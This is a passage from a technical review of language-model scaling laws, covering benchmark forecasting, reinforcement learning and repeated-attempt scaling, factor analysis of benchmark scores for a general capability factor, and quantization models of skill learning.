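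A study at Apple reached a much more optimistic conclusion a few months later. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and fitted benchmark accuracy *Q* directly to training compute *C*, after rescaling multiple-choice scores so that guessing counts as zero:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

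The team trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens, and tested them on 12 benchmarks covering general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and used it to predict the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average. The error was 0.5 points on SciQ (science questions) and 5.6 points on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). In a separate comparison, the direct formula was off by 1.5 points, and two versions of the two-step method were off by 4.4 and 4.7. The team attributes the two-step method's larger errors to errors in the first step growing in the second.

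The formula has the same shape as the one in Schaeffer's argument. If the loss on an answer's tokens is a power law in compute, then *e*^(−*kℓ*) becomes this curve, which is nearly flat at first, steepest at 37% and then levels off. So the formula Schaeffer and colleagues used to show how gradual improvement could produce a jump also predicts real scores quite well. Krajewski and colleagues chose it because it fitted, though, and don't offer Schaeffer's argument as an explanation.

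The two studies disagree largely because they looked at different cases. Krajewski and colleagues kept the mixture of training data and the training method fixed and plotted scores against compute, so the choice of validation text could not affect the result. They used 12 popular benchmarks, whereas Lourie, Hu and Cho's 46 tasks included some from BIG-Bench, where abrupt rises are common. Krajewski and colleagues' formula allows an S-shaped rise, and they fitted it only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance. When they trained on C4 alone, scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance, and only eight tasks were usable. They conclude that scores become predictable above a threshold that differs from task to task, as long as the data stay the same. Lourie, Hu and Cho could accept that conclusion, but it does little to help predict when a model will cross the threshold.

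### Forecasting from models that score near zero

The excluded runs matter most for emergence. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues at Stanford (2026) found a way to use them by giving models part of a worked solution with each problem. With long enough hints, even small models solve some problems, and their accuracy rises smoothly as the hints get longer. Longer hints have much the same effect as more compute, so the researchers could fit a single S-shaped surface to both and use it to predict the accuracy of a large model with no hints.

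They tried this on a series of models trained in the same way with different amounts of compute. Without hints, the models scored near zero on GSM8K until training compute reached about 10²² operations. The method used only models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to predict the score of a model with a thousand times as much compute, and came within 3 points of the true 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low. Hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3 across several model families and three difficult benchmarks. Ordinary curves can be badly wrong when they are fitted only to near-zero scores, and one predicted almost 100% for a model that scored 12%.

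If hints reveal which of two models scoring zero is closer to success, then at least part of the ability was growing before the score rose. This supports Schaeffer's view for mathematics problems with known solutions. The evidence is thinner elsewhere, since only one of the five model families was built for studying scale. The best forecasts needed a second, stronger model that had seen the solution and influenced the choice of each token. They also needed several training runs at most compute levels, and with one run per level the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2.

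### Equal loss and equal ability

Experiments support the rule that loss is a good guide to ability only when the training data stay the same. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared the loss on general text with the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions for more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. Models trained on the same data fell along a smooth curve. Changing the training data moved the curve a lot. Changing the model's size, the length of text it could take in or the training settings hardly moved it, and even a very different design moved it only slightly.

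The table shows six of their models, each with about 420 million parameters and trained on 8 billion tokens. Llama is a transformer, the standard design for language models, and Mamba uses a different design.

| Training data | Design | Average loss on general text | Average loss on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
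| C4 (web pages) | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| The Pile (mixed sources) | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |

The two Llama models trained on web pages have the same loss on general text, but their losses on the correct answers differ by 0.74. The models trained on the Pile predict general text best, but have a much higher loss on the correct answers than the models trained on educational pages. Changing the training data can therefore greatly improve benchmark results without lowering the loss on general text.

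The finding covers only loss on the correct answer, but accuracy also depends on how much probability the model gives to the wrong options. One of the Mamba models never beat chance on a set of difficult science questions, although its loss on the correct answers kept falling along the curve.

An average over all tokens also discards information that would help with prediction. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to forecast a model's benchmark scores from the first 20% of its training run. The network received the scores so far and the probabilities the model gave to 256,000 individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves based on average loss, even though the researchers gave those curves the true future loss. A version of the network that received only average probabilities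 did worse on eight of ten groups of tasks than a version that received no information about loss. The logistic curves' error was about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on familiar ones. These results suggest that task performance is more predictable than simple formulas make it look.

### Reinforcement learning

Developers rarely release a model straight after pretraining. Many of them go on to use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and the training algorithm makes the successful kinds of attempt more probable. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a scaling law for this stage. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on it, a GPU-hour being an hour's work by one AI chip. For the share of problems solved, they fitted a curve that levels off:

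$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

*R* is the share of problems solved after spending compute *C* on reinforcement learning, *R*₀ is the share solved at the start, and *A* is the ceiling. *C*mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and *B* sets how steep the rise is. For the method the team recommends, *B* was about 2. With that value, a model has made 20% of its eventual gain at half of *C*mid, 80% at twice *C*mid and 94% at four times *C*mid.

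The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a training run on a model with 8 billion parameters, and the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours stayed close to its predictions. This covers only a doubling of compute, whereas researchers extrapolate pretraining loss much further. The team also measured success on new problems from the same collection as the training problems, which is easier to predict than success on different tasks. In runs that processed few problems at a time, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving while scores on problems from the training collection continued to rise.

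The ceiling *A* depends on the model and the training method. In one experiment, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens per problem instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A flattening curve therefore means that one model is approaching the limit of one training method, and developers can change the model or the method.

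It can also be hard to tell whether there is a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares this S-shaped curve with a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling. Both fitted the measured range almost perfectly, because the middle of an S-shaped curve is nearly straight and most training runs stop before it flattens. Both gave reliable predictions up to about twice the compute in mathematics, but less consistent ones on coding and planning tasks.

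### More computation at answer time

A finished model can do better if it spends more computation on each answer, either by reasoning at greater length or by making several attempts. For repeated attempts, researchers use pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a question succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

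A model with a 5% chance of answering each question correctly scores 5% with one attempt, 40% with ten and 92% with fifty. A model with a 10% chance on half the questions and no chance on the rest also scores 5% with one attempt, but it can never exceed 50%. Two models with equal scores can therefore gain very different amounts from extra computation.

Krajewski and colleagues found that success on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, rises predictably with the number of attempts. The negative logarithm of pass@*k* fell roughly as a power law in the number of attempts, and faster for models with more training compute. A formula fitted to smaller models and at most 32 attempts predicted the remaining results to within 2.8 points on average. To benefit from repeated attempts in practice, a user needs some way to pick out the successful one, which is easier for a program that can be run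 against tests than for an essay.

The number of attempts can even change which model ranks higher. Van Adrichem and colleagues ranked seven weak models on Humanity's Last Exam by their average success per attempt and again by pass@*k*. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, agreement between the two was 0.62 with five attempts and 0.05 with fifty. They infer that there may be no single correct ordering of models by capability. The models were nearly equal, so this result challenges the idea of one scale less than it would if they clearly differed.

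### The best score for a given amount of pretraining

Because so much happens after pretraining, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well the best models score with a given amount of pretraining compute. It draws on results for about 7,000 models and, for each of six benchmarks, fits an S-shaped curve that about 98% of the models should fall below. At 10²⁴ operations, the curve is at 83% for a test of following instructions and 56% for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

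The boundary rises much more consistently with compute than the scores of models straight from pretraining do. Among those models, one trained with more compute often scores worse than one trained with less. The smooth curve describes the best results, much as the smooth loss curve describes the best-tuned models at each size.

Zhang and colleagues then checked whether a boundary fitted to models from one period held for the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. The test was fairly lenient, since even a flat line that ignored compute was off by an average of 3.6 points across all six benchmarks, compared with 2.2 for the curve. The periods were only a few months apart, but the boundaries also mostly held for models released up to March 2026.

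Mathematics was the main exception. The estimated best score for a model with 13 billion parameters on the hardest problems in a standard mathematics benchmark rose from 3% to 94% over the period the data covers. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear lead. A forecast based on model size alone would not have predicted either rise.

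## How many dimensions benchmark scores have

Mathematics scores rose much faster than knowledge scores for a given model size, so benchmark scores do not all rise at the same rate. Yet a model that beats another at mathematics usually beats it at law and coding too. Psychologists have studied the same pattern in people for more than a century, and developed methods for finding how few numbers can summarise a person's results on many tests. Researchers who apply these methods to AI models nearly always find one large dimension. They disagree about how many smaller ones there are, and their totals range from one to eight dimensions.

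### Correlations between tests

The methods start from a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, such as this invented one:

| Model | History | Law | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 29 | 21 | 36 | 34 |
| B | 48 | 52 | 26 | 34 |
| C | 46 | 54 | 56 | 44 |
| D | 48 | 52 | 66 | 74 |
| E | 79 | 71 | 66 | 64 |

A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two columns rise and fall together. The correlations for all the pairs form a correlation matrix:

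| | History | Law | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 1 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Law | 0.91 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Maths | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Coding | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 1 |

Every correlation here is positive, a pattern that psychologists call a positive manifold. Charles Spearman observed it in people's scores on mental tests in 1904 and proposed that a single "general intelligence", or *g*, explained it. The general factor is the statistical dimension that accounts for most of the variation the tests share. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) separates this pattern of correlations from the stronger claim that one mental capacity causes it. Psychologists accept the pattern in people but still argue about its cause.

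### Components and factors

Principal component analysis first rescales the columns so that they all have the same spread. It then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. In the invented table the four weights are almost equal, so this first component is close to a plain average. Its variance, called its eigenvalue, is 3.05. The four rescaled columns have a variance of 1 each, or 4 in total, so the first component accounts for 76% of the variation. The second component, which has to be uncorrelated with the first, gives positive weights to history and law and negative weights to maths and coding. It accounts for another 19%.

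The first component's share is mostly the average correlation in another form. If every pair among *K* tests has the same correlation *r*, the share is

$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

The average correlation in the table is 0.68, which gives a share of 76% for four tests. With no correlation, the share would still be 25% for four tests and 8% for twelve, so shares from collections of different sizes are not quite comparable.

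Factor analysis separates what the tests have in common from what is peculiar to each:

$$x_j = \lambda_{j1} f_1 + \dots + \lambda_{jk} f_k + e_j$$

Here *x*ⱼ is a model's rescaled score on test *j*, and *f*₁ to *f*ₖ are its levels on the *k* factors. Each *λ*, called a loading, is the weight of a factor in that test. The last term covers noise and anything specific to the test, such as an odd answer format. Principal components have no such term. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) explains that they therefore include the quirks of individual tests along with the shared ability.

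If there is only one factor, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. The history–law correlation times the maths–coding correlation should then equal the history–maths correlation times the law–coding correlation, because each is the product of the same four loadings. In the table, the first product is 0.82 and the second is 0.33, so one factor cannot reproduce these correlations.

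Two factors can describe the scores in more than one way. One description has a general ability plus a contrast between the humanities and technical subjects. Another has a humanities skill and a technical skill that correlate at 0.63. Both fit equally well, and switching between such descriptions is called rotation. A researcher who reports a general factor with minor ones beneath it may therefore be describing the same scores as one who reports several correlated abilities.

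### Rules for how many to keep

A table has as many components as it has tests, and most of the small ones are noise. Kaiser's rule keeps the components with an eigenvalue above 1, which account for more variation than a single test does. It would keep one component from the invented table, even though the difference between humanities and technical subjects is obvious. A rule that keeps enough components to cover 90% of the variation would keep two.

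The most widely respected rule is parallel analysis. The researcher generates many tables of random numbers, each the same size as the real table, and keeps a component only if its eigenvalue is larger than 95% of those from the random tables. This guards against patterns that arise by chance, which are common in small tables. In Krakauer's data on four tests, the first eigenvalue has to exceed 1.81 when there are 22 models and 2.44 when there are eight. But a real, minor dimension can easily fall below the threshold. So when parallel analysis keeps only one component, it provides no good evidence for a second, but a second may still exist.

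### One dominant factor

Ilić and Gignac (2024) carried out the best-known study of this kind. According to Kearns, they started with 3,862 entries on a public leaderboard for open models and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The average correlation between scores on 12 tests was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. They had hoped to find the separate abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but no structure with those abilities fitted the scores acceptably. They settled on the general factor plus a second factor for reading, writing and subject knowledge.

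The result is similar for newer models. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation. Every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on this factor.

*One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) used a July 2026 leaderboard snapshot with 421 model configurations and 12 benchmarks. A configuration is a model at one reasoning setting, so the same model can appear several times. The main results rest on the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variation. Its eigenvalue was 9.53, far above the threshold of 1.79 that random tables would rarely exceed. The second component's eigenvalue was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57.

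In tests of people, the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance, so models look more one-dimensional than people do. Part of the difference arises because these tables mix small, old models with the largest new ones. A study that mixed primary-school pupils with university students would also find a stronger general factor than one that tested only university students.

The studies are also less independent than they appear, because Zhu and Haznitrama's team both took their scores from the same website, Artificial Analysis. Repeated entries for the same model are a smaller concern, because when Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the first factor's share of the variation common to the tests rose from 74.5% to 90.2%.

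### Evidence for further factors

Burnell and colleagues (2023) examined 29 models on 27 tests and reported three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The largest, comprehension, accounted for only 33% of the shared variation. But it correlated at 0.43 and 0.51 with the other two, so a general factor could well underlie all three. According to Kearns, the factor model's fit was also below the usual standard in social science, as the researchers had expected with so few AI models.

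Maimon and colleagues (2026) reported eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. Zhu notes that they used Kaiser's rule, which keeps factors with eigenvalues above 1, together with a threshold for the total variation explained. Kaiser's rule is a weak filter here, because random scores in a table of that size would produce more than a dozen eigenvalues above 1.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case, using answers to individual questions. It compares six possible structures on more than 4,000 open models and six benchmarks, and prefers one with a strong general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. It calls the assumption of a single factor untenable. Larger models had much higher levels of the general factor, but size made almost no difference to the factor specific to instruction following, which depended on how developers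 had tuned the models after pretraining.

But the specific factors do not correspond neatly to the benchmarks' names. When Hardy and colleagues assigned the questions to benchmarks at random, the more flexible structures still fitted well. Their estimates of the general factor also ranked the models somewhat differently from the leaderboard's average score. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of those in the top 1% did. So even if one number is a good summary, the leading models' ranks can depend on how researchers calculate it.

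Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the scores behind the ECI. The first component explains about half the variation and has positive weights on all the benchmarks. The second only just reaches the level expected from random data, but its interpretation is unusually clear. It has positive weights on tests in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weights on tests of visual understanding and very hard mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five that score lowest are all from OpenAI.

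The pattern fits Anthropic's known focus on agentic coding, in which a model works through programming tasks on its own. Epoch AI treats it as slight evidence for the coverage account, in which scores rise together because developers work on many abilities at once. The component is borderline, though, and many of the scores are estimates. Where a model had not taken a test, the analysis used a weighted average of the scores of the five most similar models, which may make models look more alike than they are.

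A single axis is much harder to defend when human scores are included alongside those of models. Most people get nearly everything right on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. A single index can't rank people above these models on the puzzles and below them on the science questions. A four-axis extension of the ECI therefore adds nine levels of human skill as test-takers, from the average person to committees of specialists. Its axes correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks, and older question-answering tests. The best models score above every human level on the science axis but still below experts on the puzzle axis.

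Four axes predicted scores left out of the fit much better than one did, but the number of axes is uncertain. Only 6% of the table's cells contain a score, and repeated fits at first produced two different sets of axes. The analysts got a single set only after assuming that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new versions of a model tend to improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten fits put the human levels in different places. The fourth axis may mostly reflect the age of its tests, since no leading model has been run on the tests that define it best.

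### Why the counts differ

| Study | Models | Tests | How the researchers chose the number | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Parallel analysis | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Fit of structures proposed in advance | 2, one of them general |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and a variation threshold | 8 |
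| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 |

The choice of rule can change how many factors are found in the same data. On Zhu's data, parallel analysis and Kaiser's rule both keep one factor, but a criterion that weighs a model's fit against its complexity selects four. The number of models matters too, because chance produces smaller eigenvalues in larger tables. Kearns had 4,395 models, so parallel analysis could detect dimensions that it would miss with only 96. It kept five, although one of them accounted for 72% of the shared variation. That result is compatible with Zhu's single factor.

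The choice of models can even reverse a correlation. In the invented table, history and law correlate at 0.91, but without the weakest and strongest models (A and E) the correlation is −1. The three remaining models differ by at most two points on either test, and among them higher history scores happen to go with lower law scores. Something similar can happen with real models when the leading ones all score close to the maximum.

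The ADeLe Team, a group of researchers who developed a different way of evaluating models, objects that factor analysis cannot detect an ability that all the models have or all lack, because such an ability creates no differences between them. Human abilities have a stable structure across generations, but the set of AI models changes every few months, so a factor could appear or vanish as models gain an ability at different times.

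The choice of tests matters just as much. The first component of the invented table would cover 96% of the variation if the table had only the history and law columns, but 79% if it had only history and maths. Most of the popular benchmarks test academic knowledge, mathematics and coding in text. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models three tests adapted from neuropsychology, and the combined score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks. But one of the three, a set of visual pattern puzzles, correlated with that average at only 0.09. The study covered at most ten models, so these correlations are rough, but the puzzle result suggests that choosing less familiar tests could weaken the general factor.

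### What the first factor tracks

On most leaderboards, the models that score well on everything are the larger and newer ones. Kearns studied the effect of size using 19 types of task from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult BIG-Bench tasks. For each task, Kearns fitted a logistic curve of scores against the number of parameters, then correlated the models' deviations from the curve across tasks. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few pairs became slightly negatively correlated. So size explains part of the positive correlation between tasks, but among models of the same size, those that do well on one task still tend to do well on many others.

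Kearns concludes that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for size. When the analysis accounts for size and also rescales the scores with a logistic formula, the factor that had covered 72% of the shared variation is replaced by two large ones, covering 41% and 36%. But rescaling without any information about size gives almost the same result, 41% and 37%, so the split comes mainly from changing the spacing of the scores. A similar rescaling of Zhu's data had the opposite effect, raising the first factor's share from 74.5% to 91.8%. How strong a general factor appears therefore depends partly on the choice of scale, which the scores don't determine.

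Companies rarely publish the size of their leading models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. Release date accounts for about half the variation in the first factor. Zhu fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date, then repeated the factor analysis on the differences between the scores and the line. The first factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this change runs from a rise of 5.3 percentage points to a fall of 32.7, so the data are consistent with no effect. Krakauer made the same kind of adjustment for 19 models and five benchmarks. The first component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between pairs of benchmarks stayed positive.

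Neither adjustment shows that the general factor is an illusion. If larger models are better at everything because size gives them a broader ability, removing the effect of size removes part of that ability too. Zhu likewise points out that the date reflects real improvements in data and methods. The adjustments do rule out the simplest explanation, that the factor appears only because the data mix old, weak models with new, strong ones, since scores still rise and fall together once those differences are removed. Both the shared-ability account and the coverage account can explain the remaining correlation.

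### Whether reasoning models weakened the general factor

Krakauer argues that the general factor peaked in early 2024 and then weakened as developers began to specialise and models learned to reason step by step. The evidence is the first component of scores on four benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and coding, calculated separately for each period:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
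|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The fall from 92% to 64% comes from comparing eight models with four, and four is far too few to support a conclusion. Random scores for four models on four tests would give a first component that explains roughly 60% of the variance on average. Krakauer acknowledges that parallel analysis is impossible with so few models and calls the second dimension suggestive. In every group large enough to check, parallel analysis kept the first component and rejected the second.

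A fall from 92% to 77% on five benchmarks is slightly better supported, with seven models in each group. But the later group ends in September 2024, just as the first reasoning models were arriving, so reasoning models can hardly explain the fall. Leading models were also approaching the maximum score on some of the benchmarks, which can shrink correlations even if the underlying abilities are as closely related as before. When Krakauer added models one by one to a single table of four benchmarks, the first component stayed above 90% throughout, but this method would hide a recent change because the older models remain in the table.

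Krakauer also reports signs of trade-offs. Once the first component was removed from the five-benchmark scores, seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. However, removing that component produces negative correlations automatically. When the component is close to a plain average, each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, so a model that is above its own average on one test must be below it on another. With five tests, this forces the average correlation to about −0.25, almost exactly what Krakauer found. The pattern of the correlations is more informative than their sign. Competition mathematics still groups with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with coding, which suggests two groups of related skills.

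### Whether a benchmark measures something new

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. Zhu examined the construct validity of four benchmarks of economically useful work, including professional tasks, work in a computer terminal and banking procedures. Listing these benchmarks separately on a leaderboard is justified if they measure something that academic tests don't. Zhu applied two similar-sounding tests and got opposite answers.

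In the structural test, Zhu checked whether the four benchmarks form a factor of their own after the adjustment for release date. They do not, since parallel analysis keeps only one factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four benchmarks loaded most heavily on the same one. But two other benchmarks, one on hard terminal tasks and one on factual knowledge, also loaded heavily on it, and the three factors were strongly related to one another. Zhu therefore treats this pattern as a hypothesis to test on later data.

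In the predictive test, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11, using either each model's average on those 11 or its levels on three factors. With ridge regression, a linear method that keeps weights small to avoid overfitting, the average explained 77% of the variation in the economic benchmarks and the three factors explained 81%. The gain was small but statistically clear, and it appeared for the academic benchmarks too. A single average therefore leaves out some information about nearly every test, whether economic or academic.

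The conclusion depends on the prediction method. Zhu also tried two methods based on decision trees, which predict a score by repeatedly sorting models into groups. With these, three factors did worse than the single average on all four economic benchmarks, by a wider margin than their advantage under the linear method. The tree methods were also less accurate overall, and they tend to need more data than 96 models can provide, so the linear result deserves more weight. Still, the three-factor advantage is modest evidence for extra dimensions because it reverses with the method. Zhu also kept the other three economic benchmarks in the data when predicting the fourth, so some of the gain may come from their resemblance to one another.

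Kearns obtained a similarly tentative result by hiding each of the 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks in turn and predicting the best models' scores on it. A factor model that accounted for model size predicted better than principal components on 12 of the tasks. Its average error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for principal components, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The structural and predictive tests can give different results because they use different standards. Parallel analysis counts a dimension as a factor only if it accounts for more variation than chance would produce in a table of that size. A much weaker dimension can still improve predictions slightly. One number is usually enough for a rough ranking of models released over several years, but someone choosing between two recent models for a particular job may need the information it leaves out.

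### Profiles of demands instead of factors

The ADeLe Team thinks researchers should stop trying to discover dimensions from scores. Its method, ADeLe (short for "AI evaluation with demand levels"), uses 18 abilities that the team defined in advance, such as attention, comprehension, several kinds of reasoning and knowledge of different sciences. A written guide for each ability describes what makes a question demand more or less of it. After rating the questions in a benchmark, the team can plot how often a model succeeds at each level of each demand. It has done this for 15 models.

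Because the ratings describe the questions, they can also show whether a benchmark tests what its name suggests. The team compared what 14 benchmarks were supposed to measure with what their questions actually measured, and found no overlap for nine of them.

Factor analysis describes how models differ from one another, so it cannot detect a weakness they all share, as the ADeLe Team's own point about shared abilities implies. If every model in the invented table lost 20 points in coding, all of them would have an obvious weakness, but every correlation and factor would stay the same. The team's main objection to factor analysis is that general-purpose models cannot both have only one to three underlying abilities and be as uneven as they plainly are. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because models can be uneven in the same way.

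A dominant factor is therefore compatible with very uneven abilities, so the number of factors is not a count of abilities. In the four-axis index, for example, the models' weakness at abstract puzzles and strength in science became much more conspicuous once the table included people with the opposite pattern.

The better argument for ADeLe is that it predicts which individual questions a model will answer correctly. Given one question that a model gets right and one that it gets wrong, ADeLe assigns the first a higher chance of success 73% to 85% of the time, depending on the model, even on new tasks. Guessing would give 50%. The most advanced model in that comparison was OpenAI's o1, so it is unclear how well the scales work for today's models. The researchers also chose the number of scales, 18, rather than discovering it. A detailed profile is still compatible with a general factor,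 because a model could improve on all 18 scales at once.

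## How separate skills can produce smooth curves and correlated scores

A model that acquires many separate skills, each of them suddenly, can still have a smooth loss curve, and test scores can yield a strong general factor even when no general ability underlies them. So although both patterns suggest that one underlying quantity is rising, neither establishes it.

### A power law from skills learned one at a time

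Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a language model's knowledge consists of indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact, a rule of grammar or a method for adding numbers, and a model has either learned it or not. Models learn the most often needed skills first. The *k*th skill in this order is the one that matters for a share

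$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{Z}$$

of all predictions, where *α* sets how quickly skills become rarer and *Z* makes the shares add up to 1.

Suppose every prediction depends on exactly one skill, and its loss is *b* before the model learns that skill and *a* afterwards. After *n* skills, the average loss is

$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha Z}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

The approximation replaces the sum with the area under the curve *k*^−(*α*+1) from *n* onwards, which is *n*^−*α*/*α*. So the loss above the floor *a* is a power law in the number of skills learned, *n*, even though each skill is learned all at once.

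If *α* is 1, the second skill matters a quarter as often as the first and the third a ninth as often:

| Skills learned | Share of predictions that still lack their skill |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39% |
| 10 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 0.60% |
| 1,000 | 0.061% |

The hundredth skill lowers this share from 0.611% to 0.605%. On the few predictions that depend on it, the loss drops at once from *b* to *a*, but the step is too small to notice in the average loss.

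To get a scaling law for model size, Michaud and colleagues assume that each skill takes up the same number of parameters, so a model with ten times the parameters holds ten times the skills. The exponent for size is then *α*. For data, they assume that a model learns a skill after seeing a fixed number of examples of it. With *α* = 1, the hundredth skill is a hundred times rarer than the tenth, so going from 10 skills to 100 takes a hundred times the data. In general, the exponent for data is *α*/(*α* + 1), which is smaller than the exponent for size.

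Real training runs don't fit that last prediction well. In the refitted version of Hoffmann's law, the exponent for size is 0.35, so the exponent for data should be 0.26, but it is 0.37. The faulty constants that Hoffmann and colleagues first published included a data exponent of 0.28, which would have made the prediction seem fairly accurate.

### Tests of the quantization model

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial dataset of 500 tasks. In each task, a network must determine whether the number of ones in three fixed positions of a string of bits is odd or even, and the tasks' frequencies follow a power law. When they trained small neural networks on this mixture, the loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped sharply, while the average loss fell smoothly. The mechanism therefore works, at least on data they had built from separate skills.

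The evidence from language is less clear. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven models from Pythia, a family of open language models, on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size, as the simple theory requires, but on most it dropped at several sizes. They suggest that predicting these tokens takes several skills. This makes the theory hard to refute, since enough small steps can approximate any gradual curve. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and concede that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation. Even the sharp drops might be noise, because each size was trained only once.

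They also tried to find the skills directly. For 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well, they calculated how training on each token would change the model's parameters, then grouped tokens whose changes were similar. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing a numerical sequence. If the groups correspond to skills, their sizes should fall with rank along a slope of −1.08, given how fast Pythia's loss falls with model size. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The test is weak because that range is compatible both with a loss that falls by 3% with each doubling of model size and with one that falls by 26%.

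The quantization model also treats size and data as separate limits, although larger networks learn more from the same data. Xu and colleagues trained networks on limited text and found that their own formula, in which size and data interact, predicted the loss better than a scaling law taken from the quantization model. Their formula is based on the same picture of skill learning, so the result counts against the model's details more than against its general idea.

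### Skills learned in sequence

In the quantization model, a network learns all its skills in parallel and finishes the common ones first. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, found that a network learned its skills in a way closer to one after another. They trained it on two tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. If it had learned them in parallel, the rare task should have taken ten times as long, but it took only about twice as long. The network began to improve rapidly on the rare task only when it had finished the common one.

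They trace this to the training algorithm. Many algorithms rescale the adjustment to each parameter, so a weak signal can produce almost as large a step as a strong one. While the network is still learning both skills, the common one largely determines the direction of nearly every step. Once the network has learned the common skill, that skill's signal fades, and the rare skill's weak signal can produce full-sized steps.

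Their Domino model simplifies this to a strict sequence in which every skill takes equally long to learn. Ten times the training then gives ten times the skills, and the exponents for data and size are equal, which is closer to the measured exponents of 0.37 and 0.35. But in simulations the strict sequence held only for the first few skills, and only when skill frequencies fell steeply. Real networks trained on Michaud's artificial tasks with the best settings tended to have exponents between the two models' predictions. Liu and colleagues don't claim the Domino model fully describes scaling.

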